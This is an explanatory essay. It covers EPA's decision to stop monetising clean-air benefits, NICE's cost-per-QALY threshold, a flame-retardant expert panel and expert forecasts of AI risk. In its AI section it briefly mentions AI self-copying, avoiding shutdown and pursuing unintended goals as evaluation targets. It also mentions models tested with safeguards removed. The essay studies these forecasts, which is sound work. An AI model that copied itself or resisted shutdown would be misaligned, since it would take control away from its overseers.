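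The dispute is about benefit estimates in general, including those that don't rely on EPA's expert panel on fine particles. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026) reports that the panel's results appeared in dozens of EPA analyses in the 2000s and 2010s. But *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Milford 2026) explains that the 2024 turbine estimates based the risk of death on two epidemiological studies, one of 1.6 million adults and one of 68.5 million older people. EPA's new policy rules out money values based on either expert panels or epidemiological studies.

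Some critics of EPA's past methods agree that the estimates were too confident. Susan Dudley, who directs a centre for regulatory studies at George Washington University, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* that EPA exaggerated the benefits by making cautious assumptions at several steps, so that the errors compounded. She has four main objections:

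- For some rules, EPA multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by a national average benefit per ton, although the harm depends on where people live.
- It treated all fine particles as equally harmful, whether they were toxic substances or ordinary dust.
- It assumed that cleaner air would prevent deaths even at concentrations below those that researchers had studied.
- It gave every prevented death the same value, even though many of the people concerned were elderly.

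Dudley also finds it hard to believe that reducing fine particles accounts for half the benefits of all federal regulation. But a large total is not necessarily wrong, since nearly everyone in the country breathes the particles. Her objections about location, toxicity and low concentrations are stronger, because they concern assumptions that research could test. She does not think these objections justify EPA's decision, though. She wants EPA to publish its most likely estimates with a reasonable range, and says that ignoring the benefits altogether is not a solution.

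Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had been publishing ranges for decades. Its software routinely calculated percentiles for the number of health effects and their monetary value. When two major studies gave different death rates, EPA reported both results and warned readers not to average them, because it did not know which was more likely to be right. EPA (2006) also gave a range of monetary values in its analysis of that year's particle standards. Hubbell is defending his own work, since he led the team that developed the software, but anyone can check the published ranges.

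They also accuse EPA of applying a stricter standard to benefits than to costs. Costs are uncertain too, for example because companies may find cheaper ways to comply. The turbine analysis discusses this uncertainty in six lines and concludes that its cost figures may be too high, but still publishes them. Leaving out only the benefits biases the comparison towards weaker rules.

### What has happened since

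The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that staff were told in an internal email to put wording similar to the turbine rule's into the analysis of every new clean-air rule from EPA's air office. Milford reports that by the summer EPA had also finalised weaker standards for municipal waste incinerators than it had proposed in 2024, without estimating the health benefits lost.

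EPA had also proposed looser rules for plants that sterilise products with ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. It estimated the savings to industry but not the harm to health. That omission was less of a change from past practice, because EPA had seldom quantified the benefits of cutting pollutants other than fine particles and ozone.

The change's effect on the rules themselves is uncertain. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had mostly used the dollar values to win support for rules rather than to choose them, and that he did not expect any outcome to change. Hubbell agreed that the new policy has no direct effect on whether national air-quality standards are legal, but said the policy makes it harder to tell the public what the standards would do for their health. EPA gave no date for resuming the estimates.

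### Whether uncertainty justifies leaving out a number

EPA's complaint about false precision is a good argument against publishing a single figure, but not against publishing a range. Robinson argues in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that even a wide range, such as $500 million to $1 billion, is more useful than no information. Officials can compare a rule's cost with both ends of the range, as they could with the twelve experts' separate estimates, and see whether the uncertainty affects the decision. Industry can also lose when there is no range, because it can't point to a figure showing that a rule costs more than it is worth.

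A better argument for EPA is that the published ranges were too narrow. The gap between two studies' results does not include any doubt that applies to both, such as whether all particles are equally harmful. The Cato Institute's *Rethinking air quality regulation* similarly says that EPA's analyses overlooked deeper ambiguities. The remedy for this shared ignorance is a wider range. EPA could also report separately the benefits expected where the air already meets national limits, so that readers who doubt those benefits can leave them out.

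For some rules, even very wide uncertainty would not change the decision. In 2024, EPA estimated that a tighter national limit on fine particles would bring net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032 and cost $590 million. The low estimate is about 37 times the cost. Someone as doubtful as Expert K on the 2006 panel, who gave only a 35 per cent chance that particles cause deaths, would still expect benefits of roughly $8 billion. The turbine rule had much smaller estimated benefits, so the same doubt could matter more there.

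An agency can reasonably leave out a number when the evidence does not support even a rough range. It should then say that the size of the benefit is an open question, because readers who see a cost beside a blank may treat the benefit as zero. EPA had enough evidence to give a number. If it mainly doubted the dollar value of a life, it could have reported the number of deaths avoided without converting it into dollars, as Milford recommends. Robinson says that EPA expected the 2024 limit to prevent at least 2,000 deaths in 2032. At a cost of $590 million, that is at most $295,000 for each death prevented, compared with the $12 million that EPA has used in recent rules as the value of preventing one. Someone who thinks $12 million is too high can substitute a lower figure, and the limit is still worthwhile unless that figure is below $295,000.

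## Separating estimates from value choices in the NHS cost threshold

The $12 million that EPA uses for preventing a death is a judgement about what a reduction in risk is worth to people. For England's National Health Service (NHS), NICE compares a new treatment's extra cost with the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it brings, and normally recommends the treatment only if the cost per QALY is within a threshold range. Economists can read this threshold as a similar value judgement, or as a factual estimate of how much health other patients lose when the NHS moves money to the new treatment.

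### What the NHS gives up

If the NHS budget is fixed, spending £10 million more on a drug leaves £10 million less for other care, such as scans, nurses and hip operations. In *Health Opportunity Costs* (2020), Soares, Sculpher and Claxton call the health that this other care would have produced a health opportunity cost. If the threshold equals the cost per QALY of the displaced care, a treatment that costs less per QALY than the threshold adds more health than it displaces.

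Suppose a drug costs £10 million a year more than current treatment and adds 400 QALYs, at £25,000 each:

| Cost of a QALY from the care given up | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net effect of the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £12,936 | 773 | 373 QALYs lost |
| £20,000 | 500 | 100 QALYs lost |
| £30,000 | 333 | 67 QALYs gained |

The drug passes at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY and fails at £20,000. The same arithmetic gives the highest price the NHS can pay without losing health overall. For 400 QALYs, that is £8 million at £20,000 per QALY and about £5.2 million at £12,936 per QALY. A manufacturer can therefore make a failing drug pass by cutting its price.

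The figure of £12,936 comes from earlier research led by Karl Claxton at the University of York. His team compared spending and deaths across 152 local health bodies and could measure an effect on deaths in 11 of 23 disease areas. Counting only those deaths, and adjusting the extra years of life for their quality, the NHS was paying £28,045 per QALY. To include all the other effects on health, the team had to make three assumptions:

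- Spending reduces deaths only in the year the NHS spends the money.
- If spending reduces the years of life lost to a disease by 1 per cent, it also reduces the QALYs lost to that disease by 1 per cent.
- Spending does as much good, in proportion, in disease areas with no measurable effect on deaths, such as mental health.

With these assumptions, the estimate fell by more than half, from near the top of NICE's range at the time to well below it. The team calculated an 89 per cent chance that the cost was below £20,000. That calculation accounted for statistical uncertainty in the data on spending and deaths, but not for doubt about the assumptions.

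### What the experts thought of the assumptions

Soares and colleagues contacted 132 clinicians and 84 people from organisations that make health policy or have a major interest in it. Of these, 28 clinicians and 25 policy people took part, mostly in workshops. They answered individually, giving a best guess and the ends of an 80 per cent interval for each quantity. The policy group saw a summary of the clinicians' answers first. The analysts then pooled each group's answers with equal weighting. These are some of the pooled means, with 80 per cent intervals:

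| Quantity | Original assumption | Clinicians | Policy group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further years in which a year's spending on circulatory disease reduces deaths | 0 | 11.2 (2.4–23.7) | 15.1 (1.2–34.3) |
| Percentage fall in QALYs lost to circulatory disease, divided by the percentage fall in mortality | 1 | 2.9 (0.3–6.6) | 2.8 (0.2–6.3) |
| Effect of spending on mental health, relative to areas with a measured effect on deaths | 1 | 4.0 (0.6–8.8) | 3.9 (0.7–8.4) |

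The means are all above the original assumptions, and the other disease areas followed much the same pattern. If the experts are right, each pound buys more health than Claxton's team had assumed, so a QALY costs less. Soares and colleagues concluded that £12,936 was probably too high but did not give a new figure in their article.

The support for this conclusion is strongest on how long the effects last. The original assumption of no effect after the first year was the lowest possible value on the scale, so any expert who expected a lasting effect pushed the estimated cost down. A lasting effect is plausible, because much of the spending on circulatory disease is preventive. But the fitted curves could not represent the view that some deaths prevented in the first year would only be delayed until the second.

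The case is weaker for the ratio of QALYs to mortality. Only 5 of 27 clinicians gave answers for circulatory disease that implied a mean of 1 or less. But the pooled figures fit a lognormal curve with a median of only about 1.4 and roughly a 40 per cent chance that the ratio is below 1. Values above 6.6, the top tenth of the distribution, contribute nearly half of the mean of 2.9. The experts had said little about values that high, so the mean depends heavily on the analysts' choice of curve. Soares and colleagues also tried a gamma curve, which has a thinner upper tail. The means were generally lower, but the overall conclusions held.

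Only 7 of the 28 clinicians were confident that their answers about this ratio reflected their views. Clinicians and policy group members who were unsure often explained that each disease area covered too many different conditions. Leaving out everyone who was unsure slightly raised the means for this ratio but otherwise made little difference.

### Could anyone answer these questions?

Sampson, Firth and Towse (2021), in *Health Opportunity Costs and Expert Elicitation*, called the study valuable but disputed its conclusion. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), summarising their comment, says that the experts had "an impossible task" and that the main conclusions are therefore invalid. Soares, Sculpher and Claxton (2021) replied to three main criticisms in *Authors’ Response to*.

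One criticism was that many participants lacked the relevant expertise. Clinicians had answered questions outside their specialties, and some of the policy group had relied heavily on the clinicians' answers. Soares and colleagues replied that clinicians see the effects of NHS care directly, that generalists add breadth, and that they had asked the policy group to take the clinicians' answers into account. But clinicians mainly see the patients who receive care, while the question was how a small budget change affects a whole disease area. When the analysts used only answers from clinicians in the relevant specialty, the estimated effect of spending was lower for mental health but higher, in the first year, for musculoskeletal disease. The later effects on deaths were also generally higher for circulatory and neurological disease. Answers from outside the specialty therefore did not consistently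 raise the estimates, but this comparison cannot show whether some specialists overrated their own field.

The critics also argued that the quantities were not meaningful, because each disease area is so varied and because spending on one disease can affect others. Soares and colleagues replied that clinicians are used to such variety, and that experts in WHO's study of foodborne disease had been asked equally broad questions. Soares and colleagues had told their own experts to consider only effects within the same disease area, which makes the questions easier to answer but leaves effects on other diseases out of the total.

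Soares and colleagues said the ranges were wide because broad quantities are bound to be uncertain, and that it is better to make the uncertainty explicit. This is a fair reason to ask the experts, but not to rely on the size of their estimates. If NICE rejected the experts' answers but kept £12,936, it would still be relying on the original three assumptions, which also had very little data behind them. Claxton and Soares both worked on the original estimate and trained the experts for the elicitation, so a repeat by another team would be useful.

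Other estimates do not settle the matter. Zamora and Towse (2022) list four for the NHS in England: £18,317, £12,936, £5,000 to £15,000, and £5,000 to £10,000. All are below £20,000, but Claxton was an author of at least three, so they are not independent. *BEYOND THE MARGIN* (2026) puts the cost of a QALY from the NHS at £30,300 to £44,150, but this is an average over all spending, so it does not show what patients would lose if the NHS cut its least productive £10 million, or whichever £10 million it would actually cut.

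### The range NICE uses now

*Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out that NICE's guidance has said the right maximum is the opportunity cost of the care a new technology displaces. But NICE did not derive its range from an estimate of that cost. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) says that NICE formally adopted £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004 because this range reflected its committees' past decisions and seemed a practical compromise between affordability and access. The department itself has used £15,000 per QALY in impact assessments, based on the York research.

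On 1 December 2025, NICE (2025) confirmed that the government would raise the standard range to £25,000 to £35,000. The change, the first since 2004, took effect in April 2026. It applies to medicines and other products that go through NICE's technology appraisals. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases keep a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000. NICE recommends about 70 treatments a year and expects the change to add three to five.

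The government wanted a higher threshold to give patients better access to new medicines, improve the market for drug companies and encourage investment. Its reasons were mostly not about the health that other patients would lose. It announced the increase alongside a deal with the United States on drug prices. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* argues that industrial policy and economic growth are matters for an elected government, while NICE should remain free to choose its other methods and to judge each treatment.

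Ministers had no legal power to set the threshold when they announced the increase, so they changed the regulations in March 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses to a consultation on the new power. 57 per cent disagreed with limiting the power to the standard threshold. Many of them wanted ministers to have no such power, but some businesses wanted it to go further, so the percentage is a poor measure of support for the policy. The result was clearer on letting NICE skip consultation when ministers ordered a change, which 76 per cent opposed.

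Ministers are entitled to value things other than health, but they need an estimate of how much health their choice would forgo. The figure of £12,936 is based on spending in 2008, so it is too low to compare directly with today's range. If health-service costs had risen by half since then, it would now be about £19,400. A drug at £35,000 per QALY would then displace about 1.8 QALYs for each one it added. Supporting the drug industry might be worth that loss, but the government's impact assessment did not estimate the loss. The department argued that any effects would come from later decisions to use the power, not from the power itself.

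If ministers pay for the more expensive drugs with new money, the NHS does not have to cut existing care, though the same money could have bought other care instead. The patients who gain are also much easier to identify than those who lose, because nobody can say who will wait longer for a scan. For example, NICE has since approved the breast cancer drug Enhertu, which it had earlier rejected on cost-effectiveness grounds, and Arab News' *AstraZeneca-Daiichi breast cancer drug cleared for NHS use in England* reports that about 1,000 women a year will be eligible. NICE had also changed how it values medicines for late-stage cancer, so the new range may not be the main reason for the approval.

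### When experts recommend a policy

The panel on flame retardants had to judge both the evidence and what to do about it. The two chemicals, decaBDE and HBCD, make furniture, electronics and building materials less likely to catch fire, but they persist in the environment and may harm health. The organisers asked 34 experts to rate how much scientists knew about each step from production to illness. They received 23 responses about decaBDE and 18 about HBCD, then invited eight experts to a workshop to advise policy-makers.

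The experts largely agreed that scientists knew little about some of the most important questions. For example, 17 of 22 had low or very low confidence in what studies of people could show about decaBDE's harm to women. Yet they disagreed about what to do. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that most favoured a ban or restrictions as a precaution, while a minority wanted more data first. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the burden of proof, but some was factual, since the arguments against a ban included doubts that people were exposed to enough decaBDE to harm them and that the substitutes were any safer.

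The experts also had different ideas of what a "policy action" was. Their suggestions included monitoring the chemicals in people and food, and requiring manufacturers to do more safety tests. An expert who supported compulsory testing but not a ban could reasonably have answered yes or no when asked whether the evidence justified policy action. A count of those answers would therefore mix up disagreement about the chemicals with disagreement about what "policy action" means.

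Keune, Gutleb and colleagues (2012), in *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, describe how experts in the wider project argued about their role. One warned that scientists get into trouble when they suggest how to manage a problem. Someone else replied that a solution may involve technical issues only experts understand. Another participant was uncomfortable giving policy-makers conclusions, but later agreed to be named in the advice. The organisers sent their briefs to about 40 people in government and campaign groups, but only three policy-makers commented. One complained that the advice treated a ban as the only way to reduce exposure.

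### Who should draw the line

A common view is that experts should supply the estimates and officials should set the threshold, which is a sensible rule for who makes the final decision. An official who knows how many QALYs a drug displaces must still decide how much health to give up for the sake of industry, and a cardiologist has no special authority on that question.

But the two jobs cannot be completely separated. The estimates already include value judgements. The QALY, for example, depends on how members of the public rate different states of health. Analysts can at least state such choices and show how the results change under different ones. Officials also need experts to help work out the options. In the flame-retardant case, experts could have estimated the illness and fire deaths under a ban, a partial restriction and compulsory testing, and officials could then have chosen among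 them. Experts could still have recommended a ban, provided they explained how much their case depended on the burden of proof.

For the NHS, the simplest improvement would be to publish two figures. Independent analysts would estimate how much the NHS spends per QALY on the care it gives up, publish a range, and update the estimate as new data came in. Ministers would set the threshold and explain any gap between it and the estimate. Critics could then challenge the analysts' evidence if they thought the estimate was wrong, or question ministers if they thought support for drug companies was not worth the health lost. With only one figure, ministers can defend a high threshold as a policy choice without saying how much health they expect to be lost.

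## What expert panels say about AI risks and how accurate they have been

The analysts who estimated what a QALY costs the NHS had data on spending and deaths, and asked experts only to fill the gaps. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so estimates of AI risk have to come mostly from expert panels. Several panels have now made such estimates, and some of their forecasts can already be checked.

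### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, gained certain abilities, and if companies and governments adopted safeguards.

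| What the experts assumed | Median expert's estimate for the year |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4 per cent |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards were measures to stop users bypassing a model's restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. At the outbreak agency's threshold of 0.5 per cent, the median expert's answers would justify the precautions only if AI gained these abilities and the safeguards were missing.

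Most participants expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

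A conditional forecast also reflects whatever else the expert associates with the condition, so the median expert's estimate should not necessarily now be 1.5 per cent. An expert who did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, when asked to suppose that it does so in early 2026, may imagine that AI has advanced surprisingly fast in every other way too. But AI might do well on the test and still be of little practical help to an attacker.

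In a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after AI had passed the virology test. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although this time the question also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. There is no sign of the fivefold rise that the first panel's answers implied, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two panels had different members.

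The experts' answers varied widely around the medians. The confidence intervals in the chart of the 2025 results show how precisely the median was estimated, not how much the experts disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a factor of 200. The choice of pooling rule could therefore determine the decision, as in the outbreak example. The median is below the agency's threshold, but if the top quarter gave 1.7 per cent on average, the mean would be above 0.5 per cent even if everyone else had given the lowest answers these figures allow.

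### A laboratory trial

One reason for the spread is that experts disagree about whether an untrained person could do the laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this with 153 novices. It randomly gave some of them access to the internet, and the others access to the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025, including some without their biosecurity safeguards. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their panel what percentage of each group would succeed:

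| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8 | 16 |
| Median of the whole panel | 12 | 27 |
| Median virologist | 30 | 40 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

All three kinds of forecaster expected language models to help, but the trial found no significant difference. The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. This ranking is uncertain because the groups were small and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

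The trial is better evidence about how few novices succeeded than about how much AI helped them. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. If the true success rate with language models had been 16 per cent, as the median superforecaster expected, the chance of so few successes would have been less than 1 in 200. But a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so language models might have more than doubled a novice's chance of success without the trial detecting it.

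Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates covered a notably narrower range.

The forecasters saw the results and the other forecasts together, so nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from learning from the evidence. As in the New Zealand workshops on marine risks, some people may simply have moved towards the group. Twelve people also dropped out, which would have narrowed the range if their estimates were extreme.

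The forecasters agreed that better results for novices using AI would mean more risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with language models and 5 per cent without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent. If 50 per cent succeeded with language models, it would rise to 1.3 per cent. An agency with a risk threshold of 0.5 per cent could therefore use the result of a repeat trial as a trigger. The forecasters expected only 7 per cent to succeed with language models in a 2026 repeat, and half gave a figure between 6 and 7.5 per cent. That range amounts to about one person in a group of 77, so they seem to have stayed very close to the 2025 result, even though the repeat would use newer models.

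### Twenty-four risks and one definition of catastrophe

Many of the other harms that people fear from AI are harder to define for a forecast than the death toll in a particular year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ranging from discrimination to weapons. The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

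For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to something like democracy or privacy. The experts answered once on the assumption that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and again on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. These were the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks that the experts judged most severe:

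| Risk | No new measures (95 per cent confidence interval) | Practical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 per cent (16.9–26.4) | 12 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 per cent (15.1–27.5) | 12 per cent |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 per cent (12.1–24.8) | 11 per cent |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 per cent (12.0–21.6) | 7 per cent |
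| False information | 12.8 per cent (8.9–18.1) | between 5 and 10 per cent |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask the experts about them jointly. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a weapon could belong to either of the first two.

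A 21 per cent chance over five years is about 4.6 per cent a year, roughly 15 times the biosecurity panel's median for epidemics. Much of the gap may come from what each panel counted. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study. So would a million deaths, which would be worth $12 trillion, or 120 times as much, at the $12 million that EPA has used for each death prevented. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They had already raised the financial limit from $10 billion after finding that some AI risks cause more damage than that every year.

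The figures are also averages, not medians, so a few very high answers may have raised them, as one did in the outbreak example. The choice of experts may have raised them too, because some volunteered and all rated only risks in their own field, which are probably the ones that worry them most. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

The experts still disagreed a good deal after three rounds. They mostly agreed about who was extremely vulnerable to a risk but not about who was moderately vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle those disputes, because exposure is a matter of fact. Disputes about responsibility, such as whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for what others do with it, are mainly about values. On severity, the experts differed most over how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks without historical records, such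 as AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend.

Disagreement around this level is awkward for a regulator that wants to use the figures to set a threshold. Saeri and colleagues say that 10 per cent is only a reference level for comparing risks, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it. But they argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A regulator would need to define the harm more narrowly before applying that rule to any of these risks.

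### Splitting a risk into steps

Analysts can ask experts narrower questions by breaking a harmful scenario into steps and asking about each. The non-profit SaferAI uses this approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Its analysts describe how the harm would happen and list the quantities involved, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. They match each quantity with a test of AI ability. Experts then estimate the quantity for AI models at several levels of performance on the test, following the IDEA protocol and giving a best guess and a range. The analysts fill in the values between those levels so that they can estimate the risk from any model once they know its score.

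In an earlier study, Murray and colleagues tried this for a single step. For each of five computer-security puzzles of increasing difficulty, experts assumed that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the chance that an attacker with access to the model would successfully develop malicious software. The chance without AI was set at 25 per cent. The experts' estimates rose with the difficulty of the puzzle.

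Small disagreements about the steps can produce a large disagreement about the total. Suppose that 100 criminal gangs each attempt ten attacks a year, that 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is then $10 million. If one expert thinks AI will raise each of the four quantities by 10 per cent and another thinks it will raise each by 50 per cent, their forecasts of the damage are $14.6 million and $50.6 million. Their estimates of each quantity differ by a factor of about 1.4, but their totals differ by a factor of 3.5. The analyst can at least see which step they disagree about most and look for evidence about it.

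*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, based on historical cases and expert judgement, to estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. The estimate is 0.1 per cent, rising to 0.6 per cent if AI increases the share of science undergraduates able to make a dangerous virus by 10 percentage points and a study of attack planning also finds that AI has a significant effect. The expert reviewers' median estimates were similar, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

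Every such model assumes that the test measures something an attacker needs. AI passed the virology test years before the panel on epidemics expected, but in the laboratory trial it gave novices much less help than the panel expected. So a model that converted the test score into a novice's chance of success would probably have overestimated that chance.

### Language models as stand-in experts

A risk model with hundreds of quantities takes a lot of expert time. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, few people know both AI development and the relevant area of harm, and consulting them is expensive. SaferAI has therefore also used simulated panels, in which a language model plays several experts.

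In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested how well simulated panels work. They gave a model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each simulated expert gave an estimate with reasons, and the model could then summarise the answers anonymously and ask for revisions, as in a human Delphi study.

To check accuracy, they used three sets of computer-security tasks with known success rates for various AI systems. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others, and asked it to estimate the missing one in a single round. For the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems' success rates.

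These results are good, but the task was fairly easy. The panel had the scores of similar systems for comparison, and it relied heavily on the systems' names. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the tasks, the correlations within each kind of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. On one set of tasks, the panel's largest error was for systems that did better than any it had seen. Forecasting a new danger is more like predicting the scores of those systems than like estimating a missing score from similar ones.

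Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated panels with human ones on quantities with no known answer. On the malicious-software question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, but that panel differed from a second human panel by 16.6 points. A simulated panel can therefore be close to one group of experts and far from another. The workshop report calls calibration against real outcomes an unresolved problem and says that even the human estimates are an uncertain standard.

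The simulated panels did worse on questions about the distant future and on open-ended numbers, such as how many attackers there would be. When they repeated a well-known study of ice sheets, their median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts.

The simulated experts also do not disagree the way real ones do. In a study of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after they saw the summary. Estimates from the same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz advise against treating the final spread as a measure of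 uncertainty. On the computer-security tasks, the ranges the simulated experts gave contained the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time. An agency that wants to know how far opinions differ still has to ask people, or at least several different models.

Simulated panels are more useful for testing questions. According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30 per cent of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The researchers found the mistake in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6 per cent of the human median. A pilot with human experts could have found the same ambiguity, but repeating the pilot would have taken much longer.

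### Forecasts from 2022

The best record of how accurately people predict AI developments comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known.

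Both groups underestimated progress in AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| Score reached on a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score reached on a test of reading long texts | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
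| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. The median forecast was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

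Choosing a panel because of one success would therefore be a mistake. An agency that preferred superforecasters because they did best on the laboratory trial would have been worse off on AI test scores, where the domain experts were closer. The two results also suggest that forecasters tend to expect AI to pass tests later than it does and to overestimate how much it helps untrained people. This pattern is tentative because the second part rests on one trial.

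### Eight weeks of debate

After the tournament, some of the widest disagreements were about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why. In 2023 the organisers brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about it. The participants read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

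The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The organisers had picked people because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be on an ordinary panel. It is still large enough to change a decision. A precaution that costs 1 per cent of the loss it would prevent is easily worthwhile on the worried group's estimate and far too expensive on the sceptics'.

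The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

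Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. These outcomes included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being.

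The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Both comparisons are reasonable, and no forecast about the next few years can show which one fits AI.

### What short-run accuracy shows about rare harms

The most accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not have distinctive views about long-run risks that an agency could give more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various long-run risks. The laboratory trial gave a similar result. The 15 people who forecast the trial best had a median outbreak estimate of 0.18 per cent, somewhat below the full panel's 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of their estimates still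 ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent.

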